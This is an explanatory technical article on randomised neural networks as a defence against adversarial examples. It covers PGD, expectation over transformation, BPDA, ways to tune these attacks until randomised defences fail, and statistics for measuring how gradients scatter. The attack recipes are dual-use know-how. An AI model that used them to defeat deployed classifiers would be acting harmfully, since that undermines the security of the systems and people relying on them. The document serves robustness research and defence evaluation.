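# Gradient diversity as a defence for randomised neural networks

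## Randomised networks and the gradient an attacker cannot see

A randomised neural network is a classifier that randomly alters its input, its internal signals or its own weights each time it makes a prediction, so the same image sent twice passes through two slightly different networks. Researchers have proposed such networks as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them. Most of these attacks follow the classifier's gradient, and a classifier that changes with every prediction has no single gradient to follow. Attackers got round this by using a substitute gradient, which worked because the gradients of the different versions of the network tended to point in similar directions. In *GradDiv*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2021) therefore proposed training randomised networks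 to have greater gradient diversity, meaning that these directions are more scattered.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Let f be a classifier and x an image with correct label y. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) call x + δ an adversarial example if f misclassifies it and a person cannot see the difference between it and x. Nobody has a good formula for what a person can see, so the field instead limits the size of δ to a perturbation budget, ε.

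Perturbation size usually means one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. CIFAR-10, the standard test bed, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The usual ℓ∞ budget there is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. These budgets allow very different perturbations. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ budget gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by half its range. A robustness figure therefore has to be reported with its norm and budget.

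To find a damaging δ, the attacker uses the same quantity that guided the network's training. The classification loss L(f(x), y) is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Its derivative with respect to the input is the loss gradient, g = ∇ₓL(f(x), y). It has one entry per image value and points where a small change raises the loss fastest. For a small perturbation the loss rises by roughly the inner product of δ and g. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker gets the most from that product by moving every value by the full ε, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, an attack of one step:

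x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Suppose the gradient entries for three image values are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.002. The step is then +ε, −ε and +ε, and the predicted rise in loss is 0.402ε. The step depends only on the signs of the entries. Under an ℓ2 budget, it also depends on their sizes, because the attacker moves along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

The prediction is good only near x, because the loss surface curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. The attacker starts at x, or at a random point within the budget, and repeats

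xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) ]

where α is the step size and Π is a projection that brings the image back inside the limits. For ℓ∞ the projection is simple clipping: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original returns to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the valid colour range returns to that range. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, both common settings, four steps in a constant direction reach the edge, and the remaining steps search along it.

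All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient. A white-box attacker can, because they have full access to the network and the details of its defence. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs. They can estimate the gradient by sending many slightly different queries, or build a perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Randomness particularly hinders the query method because the outputs vary, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) note in *Adv-BNN* that this can considerably increase the number of queries needed. The white-box attacker is the harder test, and matters most for a defence whose design will eventually become public.

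Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If an attack fails on an image, a better attack may still succeed, so each measured figure is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation within the budget.

### Adversarial training and the figure to beat

The most successful defence so far involves no randomness at prediction time. Adversarial training runs an attack against the network during training and teaches the network to classify the results correctly. Formally, it looks for weights θ that solve

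min over θ of the average, over training images, of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation, which is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images that PGD returns. Old perturbations become less effective as the weights change, so the attack has to run again on every batch of images. With the usual ten PGD steps, a training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

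RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the method's results by testing networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a network with standard training has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% on attacked ones (its robust accuracy). The 2018 network that established PGD-based adversarial training has 44.04% robust accuracy. A network by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million synthetic images, led the April 2026 listing with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported higher accuracy, 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean, for a network that does not appear in that listing. The best deterministic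 networks therefore reach about 74 to 75% robust accuracy.

MeanSparse takes the leading Bartoldson network and adds an operation that thins out its internal features. Under an attack adapted to that operation, RobustBench records a score of 73.10%, a little below the network without the addition. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse the most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 entries, at 75.28%, but that figure should not count because it is the score against AutoAttack alone. The whole apparent gain over the original network came from an attack that did not suit the defence, and randomised networks face the same risk on a larger scale.

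Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that the networks on the leaderboard had clean accuracy 7.59 percentage points lower, on average, than standard networks of the same or a closely related architecture. Improving robustness through scale also looks likely to take a great deal of computation, and Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much is used. They put human accuracy on the same attacked images at about 90% too, because some perturbations within the budget change what the picture shows.

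RobustBench excludes defences that depend on randomness at prediction time. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), this is because adaptive attacks frequently break such defences, and testing them properly takes more care and computation. Anyone judging a randomised network therefore has to run the comparison separately, with the same budget and an attack at least as strong as RobustBench's.

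### Where the randomness enters

The simplest way to randomise a network is to randomise its input. In a method that Lee and colleagues describe, Xie and colleagues resize each image to a random size and pad it with a random border of zeros before classifying it. The network's weights stay fixed, but the loss gradient varies because the attacker has to differentiate through a particular resizing and border. Adding Gaussian noise to the pixels, which Pinot and colleagues analyse, also randomises the input.

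A defence can also randomise the network's activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. Random Self-Ensemble uses noise layers to add fresh Gaussian noise to the inputs of the network's layers. The noise is present during both training and prediction, so the network learns to work with it and loses little accuracy. The designer sets the strength of the noise by hand. A similar method from Dhillon and colleagues switches off a random subset of activations and scales up the rest to compensate.

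The remaining option is to make the weights themselves random. Adv-BNN, the design of Liu and colleagues, combines this with adversarial training. It is a Bayesian neural network, meaning that each weight has a probability distribution in place of a single value. Every weight wᵢ gets two trainable numbers, a mean μᵢ and a log-spread sᵢ, and each prediction begins by drawing

wᵢ = μᵢ + exp(sᵢ) · zᵢ

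with every zᵢ an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Each training iteration has two parts. First the algorithm runs PGD against the network, with new weights at every step, looking for a perturbation that raises the expected loss over the whole distribution of weights. Then it holds the perturbed images fixed and adjusts the μᵢ and sᵢ to classify them better.

The objective in that second part includes a penalty on the distance between the learned distribution of weights and a fixed Gaussian centred on zero. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that grows without limit as the spread of a weight shrinks to zero, so training cannot lower the loss by removing the randomness. Liu and colleagues found the full penalty too strong for large networks or small datasets and scaled it down by a factor between 0 and 1.

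On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.035 (about 9/255), *Adv-BNN* reported a 14% accuracy improvement over both plain adversarial training and Random Self-Ensemble. However, the attack used in that test drew only one new set of weights per step. In *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, Zimmermann (2019) found that on STL-10, another image dataset, the advantage disappeared once the attack averaged gradients over several draws.

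Adv-BNN's objective has no term for how the gradients from different draws relate to each other. The penalty keeps the weights spread out, but networks with different weights can still have nearly parallel loss gradients. Hand-set noise in the activations can also leave the gradients nearly parallel. Lee and colleagues blame the failure of the earlier randomised defences on this omission, and they later added their own training term to Adv-BNN and other networks.

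### One draw or an average of many

Fixing the random values in a randomised network produces an ordinary deterministic network, called a sample model. A designer must choose how many sample models contribute to each answer, and researchers disagree on the number.

Pinot and colleagues treat the output as a single random label from one draw of the network, so the error on an image is the probability that this label is wrong. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, instead define the prediction as the expected output over all possible draws. Computing that expectation exactly is usually infeasible, so the network averages the class scores of a finite number of sample models and picks the class with the highest average. Zimmermann's tests of Adv-BNN averaged the scores of 40 sample models.

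Whether a network answers from one draw or averages several changes what counts as a successful attack. If a perturbed image fools 30% of the sampled models, a network that answers from one draw gets it wrong 30% of the time, and an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of causing at least one error. A network that averages 40 draws will probably get it right every time, provided the fooled models are not much more confident than the others. If the image fools 60% of the models, the single-draw network is still right 40% of the time, while the averaging network will mostly be wrong. Averaging makes the answers more consistent, whether they are right or wrong, but 40 draws require 40 passes through the network instead of one. Because the number of draws alone can change the robust accuracy measured for the same trained weights, a report of robust accuracy should include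 the number of draws behind each prediction.

### What the attacker does not know

A white-box attacker facing Adv-BNN knows every μᵢ and every sᵢ, and can draw as many sample models as time allows and compute the exact loss gradient of each. None of these is the model that will classify the perturbed image, because the network draws its zᵢ only after that image arrives. Däubener and Fischer describe this as two separate sets of draws, one that the attacker uses to compute the perturbation and one that the network uses to classify the perturbed image. This holds only if the attacker cannot predict the network's draws. If the software restarts its random number generator from a known seed for each query, the attacker can reproduce the model that will classify the image, and ordinary PGD works as before.

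Without the right gradient, the attacker needs a proxy gradient, taken from one other draw or averaged over several. The proxy need not be very accurate. In the earlier example the true entries were 0.3, −0.1 and 0.002. If the proxy has the second sign wrong, the step still raises the loss by 0.202ε, about half of what it would with every sign correct, and PGD has many more steps to make up the difference. The defence helps substantially only when the proxy is wrong about much of the gradient. That was not the case in the ordinary randomised networks that Lee and colleagues examined, where the loss gradients of different sample models were highly aligned.

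## Running an attack with averaged gradients

The usual proxy gradient is an average over many draws of the network, and the attack that uses it is called expectation over transformation (EOT). EOT was first developed for adversarial images that are printed and photographed, because ordinary ones often stop working when photographed from a new angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) treated changes of angle, lighting and noise as random transformations, and searched for a single image that would fool the classifier on average over all of them. At each step they drew new transformations, differentiated the loss through each one and followed the average gradient. They tested this on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target for each. On average, the classifier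 gave the target label to 96.4% of the transformed copies. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial surface pattern, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2.

Averaging gradients works against a defence that randomly resizes images, just as it works against the changes in size that a camera introduces. The method also extends to random activations and random weights, because a white-box attacker can sample those too.

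### One step of the attack

EOT-PGD is projected gradient descent with the averaged gradient in place of the true one. Starting from the current image xₜ, the attacker

1. draws K sets of random values, which give K sample models f₁, …, f_K;
2. computes the loss gradient of each, gₖ = ∇ₓL(fₖ(xₜ), y);
3. averages them, ḡ = (1/K) Σ gₖ;
4. moves the image by α · sign(ḡ) under an ℓ∞ budget, or by α · ḡ/‖ḡ‖₂ under an ℓ2 budget;
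5. projects the result back inside the budget and the valid colour range;
6. throws the K sample models away and draws new ones for the next step.

Suppose an image has only two values, with K = 3, α = 2/255 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If the three gradients are (0.6, 0.2), (0.5, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.5), their average is (0.3, 0.1), so both values go up by 2/255. If earlier steps moved the first value by +7/255 and the second by −3/255, the totals become +9/255 and −1/255, and the projection cuts the first back to +8/255.

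Before that cut, the step raises the three models' losses by about 0.8α, 0.1α and 0.3α, an average of 0.4α. An attacker who had drawn only the second model would have moved the first value up and the second down, raising the average loss by 0.2α. An attacker who had drawn only the third model would have lowered the average loss by 0.2α.

If the model that classifies the finished image has the gradient (−0.1, −0.4), the averaged step lowers its loss by 0.5α. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore treats EOT as a transfer attack. When the gradients are widely scattered, taking more draws does not remove the mismatch between the averaged gradient and the classifying model's gradient.

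### Fixed draws, fresh draws and many draws

The attacker could instead draw one sample model at the start and run ordinary PGD against it. The gradients are then exact, but the perturbation may exploit quirks of that one model. A small fixed set of models has the same weakness. For example, when Xie and colleagues attacked their random-resizing defence using a fixed collection of resizing patterns, the classifier still correctly labelled 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible.

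Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. When they drew new patterns at every step, accuracy fell to 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Accuracy was still 0.0% when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They broke six of the seven completely, including random resizing and stochastic activation pruning, and one partially. Stochastic activation pruning, developed by Dhillon and colleagues, switches off random activations. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step from a single draw. When the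 attack took repeated steps and averaged the gradient over 10 draws at each one (K = 10), accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

An attack can also use one fresh draw per step, which is a middle option between a fixed draw and a full average. This takes no more computation than ordinary PGD and is often enough for the attack to succeed, because much of the noise cancels over many steps. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that most such defences have too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) likewise reported that EOT was no stronger than standard PGD against its own randomised network.

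Zimmermann attacked Adv-BNN on STL-10 with 150 steps and found that further steps did not help, but averaging gradients did. At a budget of 0.035, robust accuracy was 37.6% with one fresh draw per step and 30.3% with averaged gradients, compared with 30.6% for a network with plain adversarial training. At 0.07, the figures were 21.1%, 8.6% and 10.8%. Zimmermann then retrained Adv-BNN on examples from the averaged attack, which raised its robust accuracy to 31.2% at the smaller budget and 13.4% at the larger one, a gain small enough that the choice of training settings could explain it.

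Running a weak attack several times is no substitute for averaging gradients at each step. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke Mixup Inference, a defence that blends the input with other randomly chosen images and averages the predictions. Lee and colleagues describe this attack as an application of the EOT principle. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues advise attackers to average the gradients from n queries rather than the results of n failed attacks. An iterative attack needs a stable direction at each step, and combining perturbations that each followed an unstable direction does not provide one.

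### Transformations without a useful derivative

Averaging requires a gradient from every draw, but some transformations do not provide a useful one. If a defence rounds each colour value to one of eight levels, its output is a step function with zero slope almost everywhere. The loss gradient is therefore zero too, even though a small change that moves some values to a different level could alter the prediction.

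Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The attacker uses the real transformation t to compute the prediction, but replaces it with a smooth function when passing the gradient back to the image. If t leaves the image looking roughly the same, the identity function often works. The attacker then computes the gradient at t(x) and applies it to x unchanged. To combine BPDA with EOT, the attacker does this for K random transformations and averages the gradients.

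The combined attack defeated the input transformations of Guo and colleagues. One of these randomly drops pixels and fills them in again, and another rebuilds the image from patches of clean images. Guo and colleagues had reported over 60% accuracy for their strongest versions and thought it crucial that the attacker could not know the random values. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% on ImageNet at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, and made the classifier output the wrong label they had chosen every time.

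A poor substitute function can make a weak defence look strong. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), by Raff and colleagues, applies randomly chosen image transformations in random order and at random strengths. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the original tests combined EOT with BPDA. Raff and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations, for use in the backward pass.

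Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255. Attacks using the imitation networks left 52.32% accuracy. Replacing those networks with the identity function, which needs no training, left 36.49%. Using exact gradients wherever they existed, and imitations only for the rest, left 25.24%. On a version of BaRT with only differentiable transformations, the gap between imitations and exact gradients was wider, at 65.28% against 26.06%.

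The imitation networks could not reproduce a crop, because cropping moves pixels much further than the roughly eleven pixels their layers could reach. They were also trained on untransformed images, whereas most transformations in BaRT receive an image that others have already altered. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives together, so one bad imitation can spoil the gradient for the whole chain. An attacker should therefore differentiate exactly wherever possible and use BPDA only for the remaining operations.

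### Averaging losses or averaging predictions

Let pₖ be the probability that sample model k gives to the correct label. Its cross-entropy loss is −ln pₖ. The procedure above averages these losses, but an attacker can also average the probabilities first and take the loss of the result:

- average of the losses: −(1/K) Σ ln pₖ
- loss of the average: −ln( (1/K) Σ pₖ )

For probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, these come to 1.03 and 0.69. The gradients differ as well. Differentiating the loss of the average gives

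Σ wₖgₖ, with wₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

so the three models get weights of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07 instead of a third each. The attacker concentrates on models that are still right and largely ignores the one that is already wrong. For a network that averages its probabilities before answering, this objective also matches the way the network decides.

Computing the loss from outputs averaged over K draws gives a biased estimate of the loss for the average over all possible draws. The bias arises because the logarithm is curved, and it shrinks only as K grows. Averaging the losses instead avoids this bias, but Sitawarin and colleagues found that it had the most variable gradients of the objectives they compared.

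They preferred a margin loss on averaged logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The margin is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. Because this is a subtraction, averaging before or after it gives the same gradient, as long as the same wrong class always scores highest. *Stochastic Security* (2020) offers a compromise for use with BPDA, which is to average the logits and then apply cross-entropy.

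### Dividing the computation between draws and steps

An attack with T steps and K draws per step computes KT gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result for smooth, convex problems, in which the error after T noisy steps is of order

1/T + σ/√T

where σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimate. Averaging K independent draws divides that variance by K, so the noise term becomes σ/√(KT). For a fixed total KT the noise term is the same however the attacker divides the computation, and the 1/T term favours more steps with fewer draws.

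An ℓ∞ attack that steps by the sign of the gradient needs a larger K than the formula implies. Suppose the gradient entry for one pixel is 0.9 in a third of draws and −0.1 in the others. The average is about 0.23, so the attack should increase the pixel's value, but a signed step from a single draw decreases it two times out of three. Taking more of these steps does not correct the error, because the attacker has to average the gradients before taking the sign.

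Sitawarin and colleagues varied both numbers against a defence of their own, a set of differentiable random transformations that they had tuned to be as robust as possible. On Imagenette it had 89.04% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy under three attack objectives was as follows:

| Steps × draws per step | Total gradients | Average of cross-entropy losses | Cross-entropy of averaged probabilities | Margin of averaged logits |
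|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 10 | 500 | 82.34% | 82.37% | 80.67% |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 74.81% | 73.82% | 70.67% |
| 200 × 10 | 2,000 | 73.36% | 71.05% | 66.11% |
| 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 76.06% | 68.51% | 62.48% |
| 800 × 10 | 8,000 | 71.70% | 65.06% | 58.26% |

With the margin loss, doubling the draws from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and quadrupling the steps from 200 to 800 lowered it by about 8, so each doubling of computation had roughly the same effect either way. With ordinary EOT, extra draws had no effect. The attacks with the other two objectives also kept the transformations in the same order across the K draws of each step, so comparing them with ordinary EOT does not fully isolate the effect of the objective. Keeping the same order makes the averaged gradient slightly biased but much less variable. This change alone cut accuracy under ordinary EOT from 70.79% to 51.44%.

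Step size matters more with noisy gradients because a sign step has the same length whether the average gradient is strong or almost pure noise. If a pixel is at the edge of an 8/255 budget, one step in the wrong direction removes a quarter of its displacement with α = 2/255, but only a sixteenth with α = 0.5/255. Large steps early in the attack cross the budget quickly, and smaller steps later let the noise cancel.

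Momentum helps in a similar way without requiring more gradients. The attacker keeps a running total, v ← μv + sign(ḡ), and moves along v. With μ = 0.9, this is roughly an average over the last ten steps, so old draws still contribute. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the best μ varied between settings, so they averaged six running totals with different values of μ. They also gave gradients through the network's residual blocks less weight relative to those through the connections that skip the blocks, which made the gradients of different draws agree better.

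Together these changes reduced robust accuracy on Imagenette to 6.34%, compared with 70.79% under ordinary EOT. Robust accuracy was 51% without momentum, and 23% with momentum but the ordinary loss. The stronger attacks consistently had less variable gradients, so most of the defence's apparent robustness came from noise in the attacker's gradient estimates. On CIFAR-10 robust accuracy fell much less, from 33.83% to 29.91%, which suggests that ordinary EOT had already achieved most of the possible reduction there.

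The attack was slow, needing over a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off. This slowness also hampered adversarial training, where Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 steps per example. The resulting network reached just 8.68% on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10 it reached 41.30%, below the 45.30% of a deterministic network with standard adversarial training.

An attacker can smooth the loss by averaging over slightly shifted copies of the input as well as over draws of the network. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), the gain levelled off at about 16 copies and 16 draws, and using 32 draws alone was less effective than combining the two.

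No single K suits every defence. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reported no significant gain above 10, but raising K from 10 to 20 against the defence in *DRIFT* (2025) lowered accuracy by another 6.34 points at 8/255. *Learn2Perturb* (2020) attacked Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 with 80 draws per step and measured 51.19% robust accuracy. The practical approach is to increase K until accuracy stops falling, running enough steps at each value for the attack to converge.

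### Averaging scores when there is no gradient

EOT also works with attacks that see only the network's output scores. Square, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, tries a random square-shaped change to the image and keeps it if the scores move closer to a misclassification. Against a randomised network, a useless change can look good by chance. The attacker can query each change K times and average the scores, but under a query limit this leaves fewer changes to try.

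*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, against a defence that adds a little Gaussian noise to the input. At K = 10, the query budget allowed 1,000 proposals, and the attack succeeded on 82.70% of images. At K = 25, it allowed only 400 proposals, but success rose to 96.97%. Success then fell to 92.79% at K = 50 and 83.69% at K = 100, where 100 proposals were too few.

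Their own defence multiplies all logits by a random positive number, which hides the true scores without changing the predicted label. When that number was drawn from between 0.5 and 1,000, the Square attack succeeded on 42.53% of images at K = 10 and 75.73% at K = 25. Testing only up to K = 10 would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

### Recognising an attack that is too weak

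Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a weak attack, and tests of randomised networks add two more:

- A single gradient step does more damage than many steps.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker could have used the same perturbations.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
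- A larger budget does not produce more errors.
- Accuracy is still falling at the largest K or number of steps tried.
- A different loss, optimiser or backward pass changes the result by tens of points, as happened with BaRT.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a randomised defence can show none of the original five warning signs and still get its robustness from masked gradients. So while a warning sign is good evidence that an attack is weak, the lack of any doesn't reliably show that it is strong.

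Papers from 2026 still use different values of K. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses K = 5 for an attack that builds perturbations on a randomised image-cleaning model and transfers them to other defences. Raising K from 1 to 5 strengthened the attack substantially, while raising it to 10 added little and took much longer. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) uses K = 20 for its main test, the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised networks. Its network consists of coupled oscillators with random starting states and has 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under that test. Under separate PGD attacks with K = 5 and five restarts, robust accuracy was 79.80% after 10 steps and 76.10% after 100.

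That version of AutoAttack is sometimes a weak test. It left the Imagenette defence of Sitawarin and colleagues with 88.62% accuracy, almost the same as with no attack. They argue that AutoAttack is weak on randomised networks partly because it stops at the first misclassification, which may result from one unlucky draw.

Habibi and colleagues' network passed some of the usual checks. More PGD steps did more damage, and Square, which left accuracy at 81.81%, did less damage than the white-box attacks. But perturbations they built on an ordinary ResNet-50, without using the defended network, lowered its accuracy to 70.59%. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%, which is below that of the best deterministic networks, although the main test had ranked it above them. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the figure further.

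## Measuring how widely the gradients scatter

How well an averaged gradient works depends on how similar the sample models' loss gradients are. Anyone with white-box access can measure this similarity with little computation and without running an attack. An EOT attack with 20 steps and K = 20 computes 400 gradients per image, while some of the published measurements described below used only 32 or 100.

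### Mean cosine and mean resultant length

We fix one image x with label y, draw n sample models independently, and compute the loss gradient gᵢ of each. Dividing each gradient by its length gives a unit vector vᵢ = gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖₂. The inner product vᵢ·vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

The mean pairwise cosine is the average over all pairs of different draws:

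ĉ = (1/(n(n−1))) Σ vᵢ·vⱼ, summed over i ≠ j

The mean resultant length is the length of the average unit vector:

ρ̂ = ‖(1/n) Σ vᵢ‖₂

The hats mark estimates from n draws, while c and ρ are the values for the network's whole distribution of sample models. *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds* (2024) interprets ρ̂ geometrically. If each unit vector is a point on a sphere of radius 1, ρ̂ is the distance from the sphere's centre to the points' centre of gravity.

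For two independent draws v and v′, the expected value of v·v′ is E[v]·E[v′] = ‖E[v]‖², so c = ρ². A network with ρ = 0.5 therefore has a mean cosine of 0.25. The estimates ĉ and ρ̂ do not satisfy this relation when n is small.

### Correcting for the number of draws

Expanding ρ̂² gives n² inner products, all divided by n². In n of them a vector meets itself, which gives 1 each time. The other n(n−1) add up to n(n−1)ĉ. Hence

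ρ̂² = 1/n + ((n−1)/n)·ĉ

If all n gradients are at right angles, ĉ is 0 but ρ̂ is still 1/√n. That is 0.58 for n = 3, 0.18 for n = 32 and 0.10 for n = 100. A small sample can therefore make unrelated gradients look as if they share a direction. Solving for ĉ removes the effect:

ĉ = (nρ̂² − 1)/(n − 1)

Jabbar, Jiang and Popov (2026), in *Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution*, give this formula as an unbiased estimator of ρ², meaning that its average over repeated samples is exactly ρ². This holds whenever the draws are independent and the vectors have unit length. The corrected value of ρ is the square root of ĉ, or 0 if ĉ is negative. Neuroscientists make the same correction when they measure how closely brain signals are synchronised. In *Effect of amplitude correlations on coherence in the local field potential*, the corrected and uncorrected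 measures agreed closely except near zero, where the uncorrected one was too high.

Lee and colleagues drew 100 gradients from each of two networks at the first test image in MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The first network was an ordinary Adv-BNN, and the second was an Adv-BNN trained to scatter its gradients. ρ̂ was 0.64 for the first and 0.15 for the second, about 75% lower. The mean cosine was about 0.40 for the first and about 0.013 for the second, 97% lower.

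Much of the remaining 0.15 comes from the sample size, since 100 gradients at right angles to one another would give 0.10. Correcting for this lowers ρ to 0.11. The second network's gradients still kept a weak common direction. Their ĉ is 0.013, whereas 100 directions drawn uniformly in MNIST's 784 dimensions would nearly always give a ĉ within about 0.001 of zero.

The correction matters even more during training, where Lee and colleagues use only three gradients per image. With so few, a ρ̂ of 0.58 in a training log may mean no alignment, while the same value from 100 draws corresponds to a mean cosine of 0.33.

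### The concentration parameter

Another way to summarise the directions is to fit a probability distribution to them. The usual choice is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. Its density at a unit vector v is

C(κ) · exp(κ u·v)

where u is the mean direction, C(κ) makes the total probability 1, and κ is the concentration parameter. At κ = 0 all directions are equally likely, and as κ grows they gather around u. For an input with p values, κ determines ρ through a ratio of modified Bessel functions:

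ρ = I_{p/2}(κ) / I_{p/2−1}(κ)

This equation has no simple solution for κ, so researchers often use an approximation by Banerjee and colleagues:

κ̂ = ρ̂(p − ρ̂²)/(1 − ρ̂²)

Lee and colleagues print ρ̂ where this formula has ρ̂² in the first bracket, but the difference is negligible with hundreds of input values. Both versions give about 851 for the ordinary network in the MNIST example and 121 for the other network.

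κ̂ inherits the small-sample error of ρ̂. A hundred gradients at right angles would give a κ̂ of 79, and using the corrected ρ in the example lowers 121 to about 90. No formula can remove the error entirely, because Jabbar and colleagues proved that κ has no unbiased estimator for any sample size or dimension. Any quantity that has one must be a smooth function of κ², including at zero, and the square root is not smooth there. In their simulations with two dimensions, κ = 1 and 20 samples, squaring the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of κ overstated κ² by 40% on average. With 100 dimensions and κ = 1, every estimator they tried did poorly. Image gradients have many more dimensions than that, and a good defence makes κ small relative to them, so κ̂ is least reliable for the networks of most interest.

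κ also depends on image size. A ρ of 0.5 corresponds to a κ of about 520 on MNIST, 2,050 on CIFAR-10 and 18,400 on STL-10, whose images are 96 × 96 pixels in colour. Lee and colleagues accordingly explain the higher values they found on STL-10 by its higher dimension, and they divide κ̂ by p when they use it in training.

Finally, the fitted distribution has a single peak, but the distribution of real gradients may not. Suppose half the sample models have gradients in one direction and the other half in a single direction at right angles to it. Then ρ is 0.71, and the fitted distribution is densest halfway between the two directions, where there are no gradients. The mean cosine, 0.5, is still correct because calculating it requires no assumption about the distribution's shape.

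### Opposite and duplicate gradients

The mean cosine can be near zero either because the gradients are all nearly at right angles or because positive and negative cosines cancel. Averaging the squares or absolute values of the cosines separates these cases, because neither can be negative and so they cannot cancel.

The inner products vᵢ·vⱼ form an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal, and its determinant summarises all the pairs in one number. The determinant is the squared volume of the n-dimensional box, generally slanted, whose edges are the unit vectors. For two gradients at an angle θ, the box is a parallelogram and the determinant is 1 − cos²θ. The determinant is 1 when all the gradients are at right angles to each other and 0 when the box is flat, which happens if any gradient is a linear combination of the others.

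The following table compares the measures for four gradients:

| Arrangement | ĉ | ρ̂ | Mean squared cosine | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same direction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All at right angles | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Two in one direction, two in the opposite direction | −0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two in one direction, two at right angles to them | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0 |

With opposite gradients, a step in either direction would raise the loss of half the sample models. ρ̂ alone suggests perfect scatter because the average gradient is zero, but the mean squared cosine of 1 shows that the gradients lie along one line. The determinant is also 0, but a single duplicate pair is enough to make it 0, as in the last row, where the gradients are fairly well spread.

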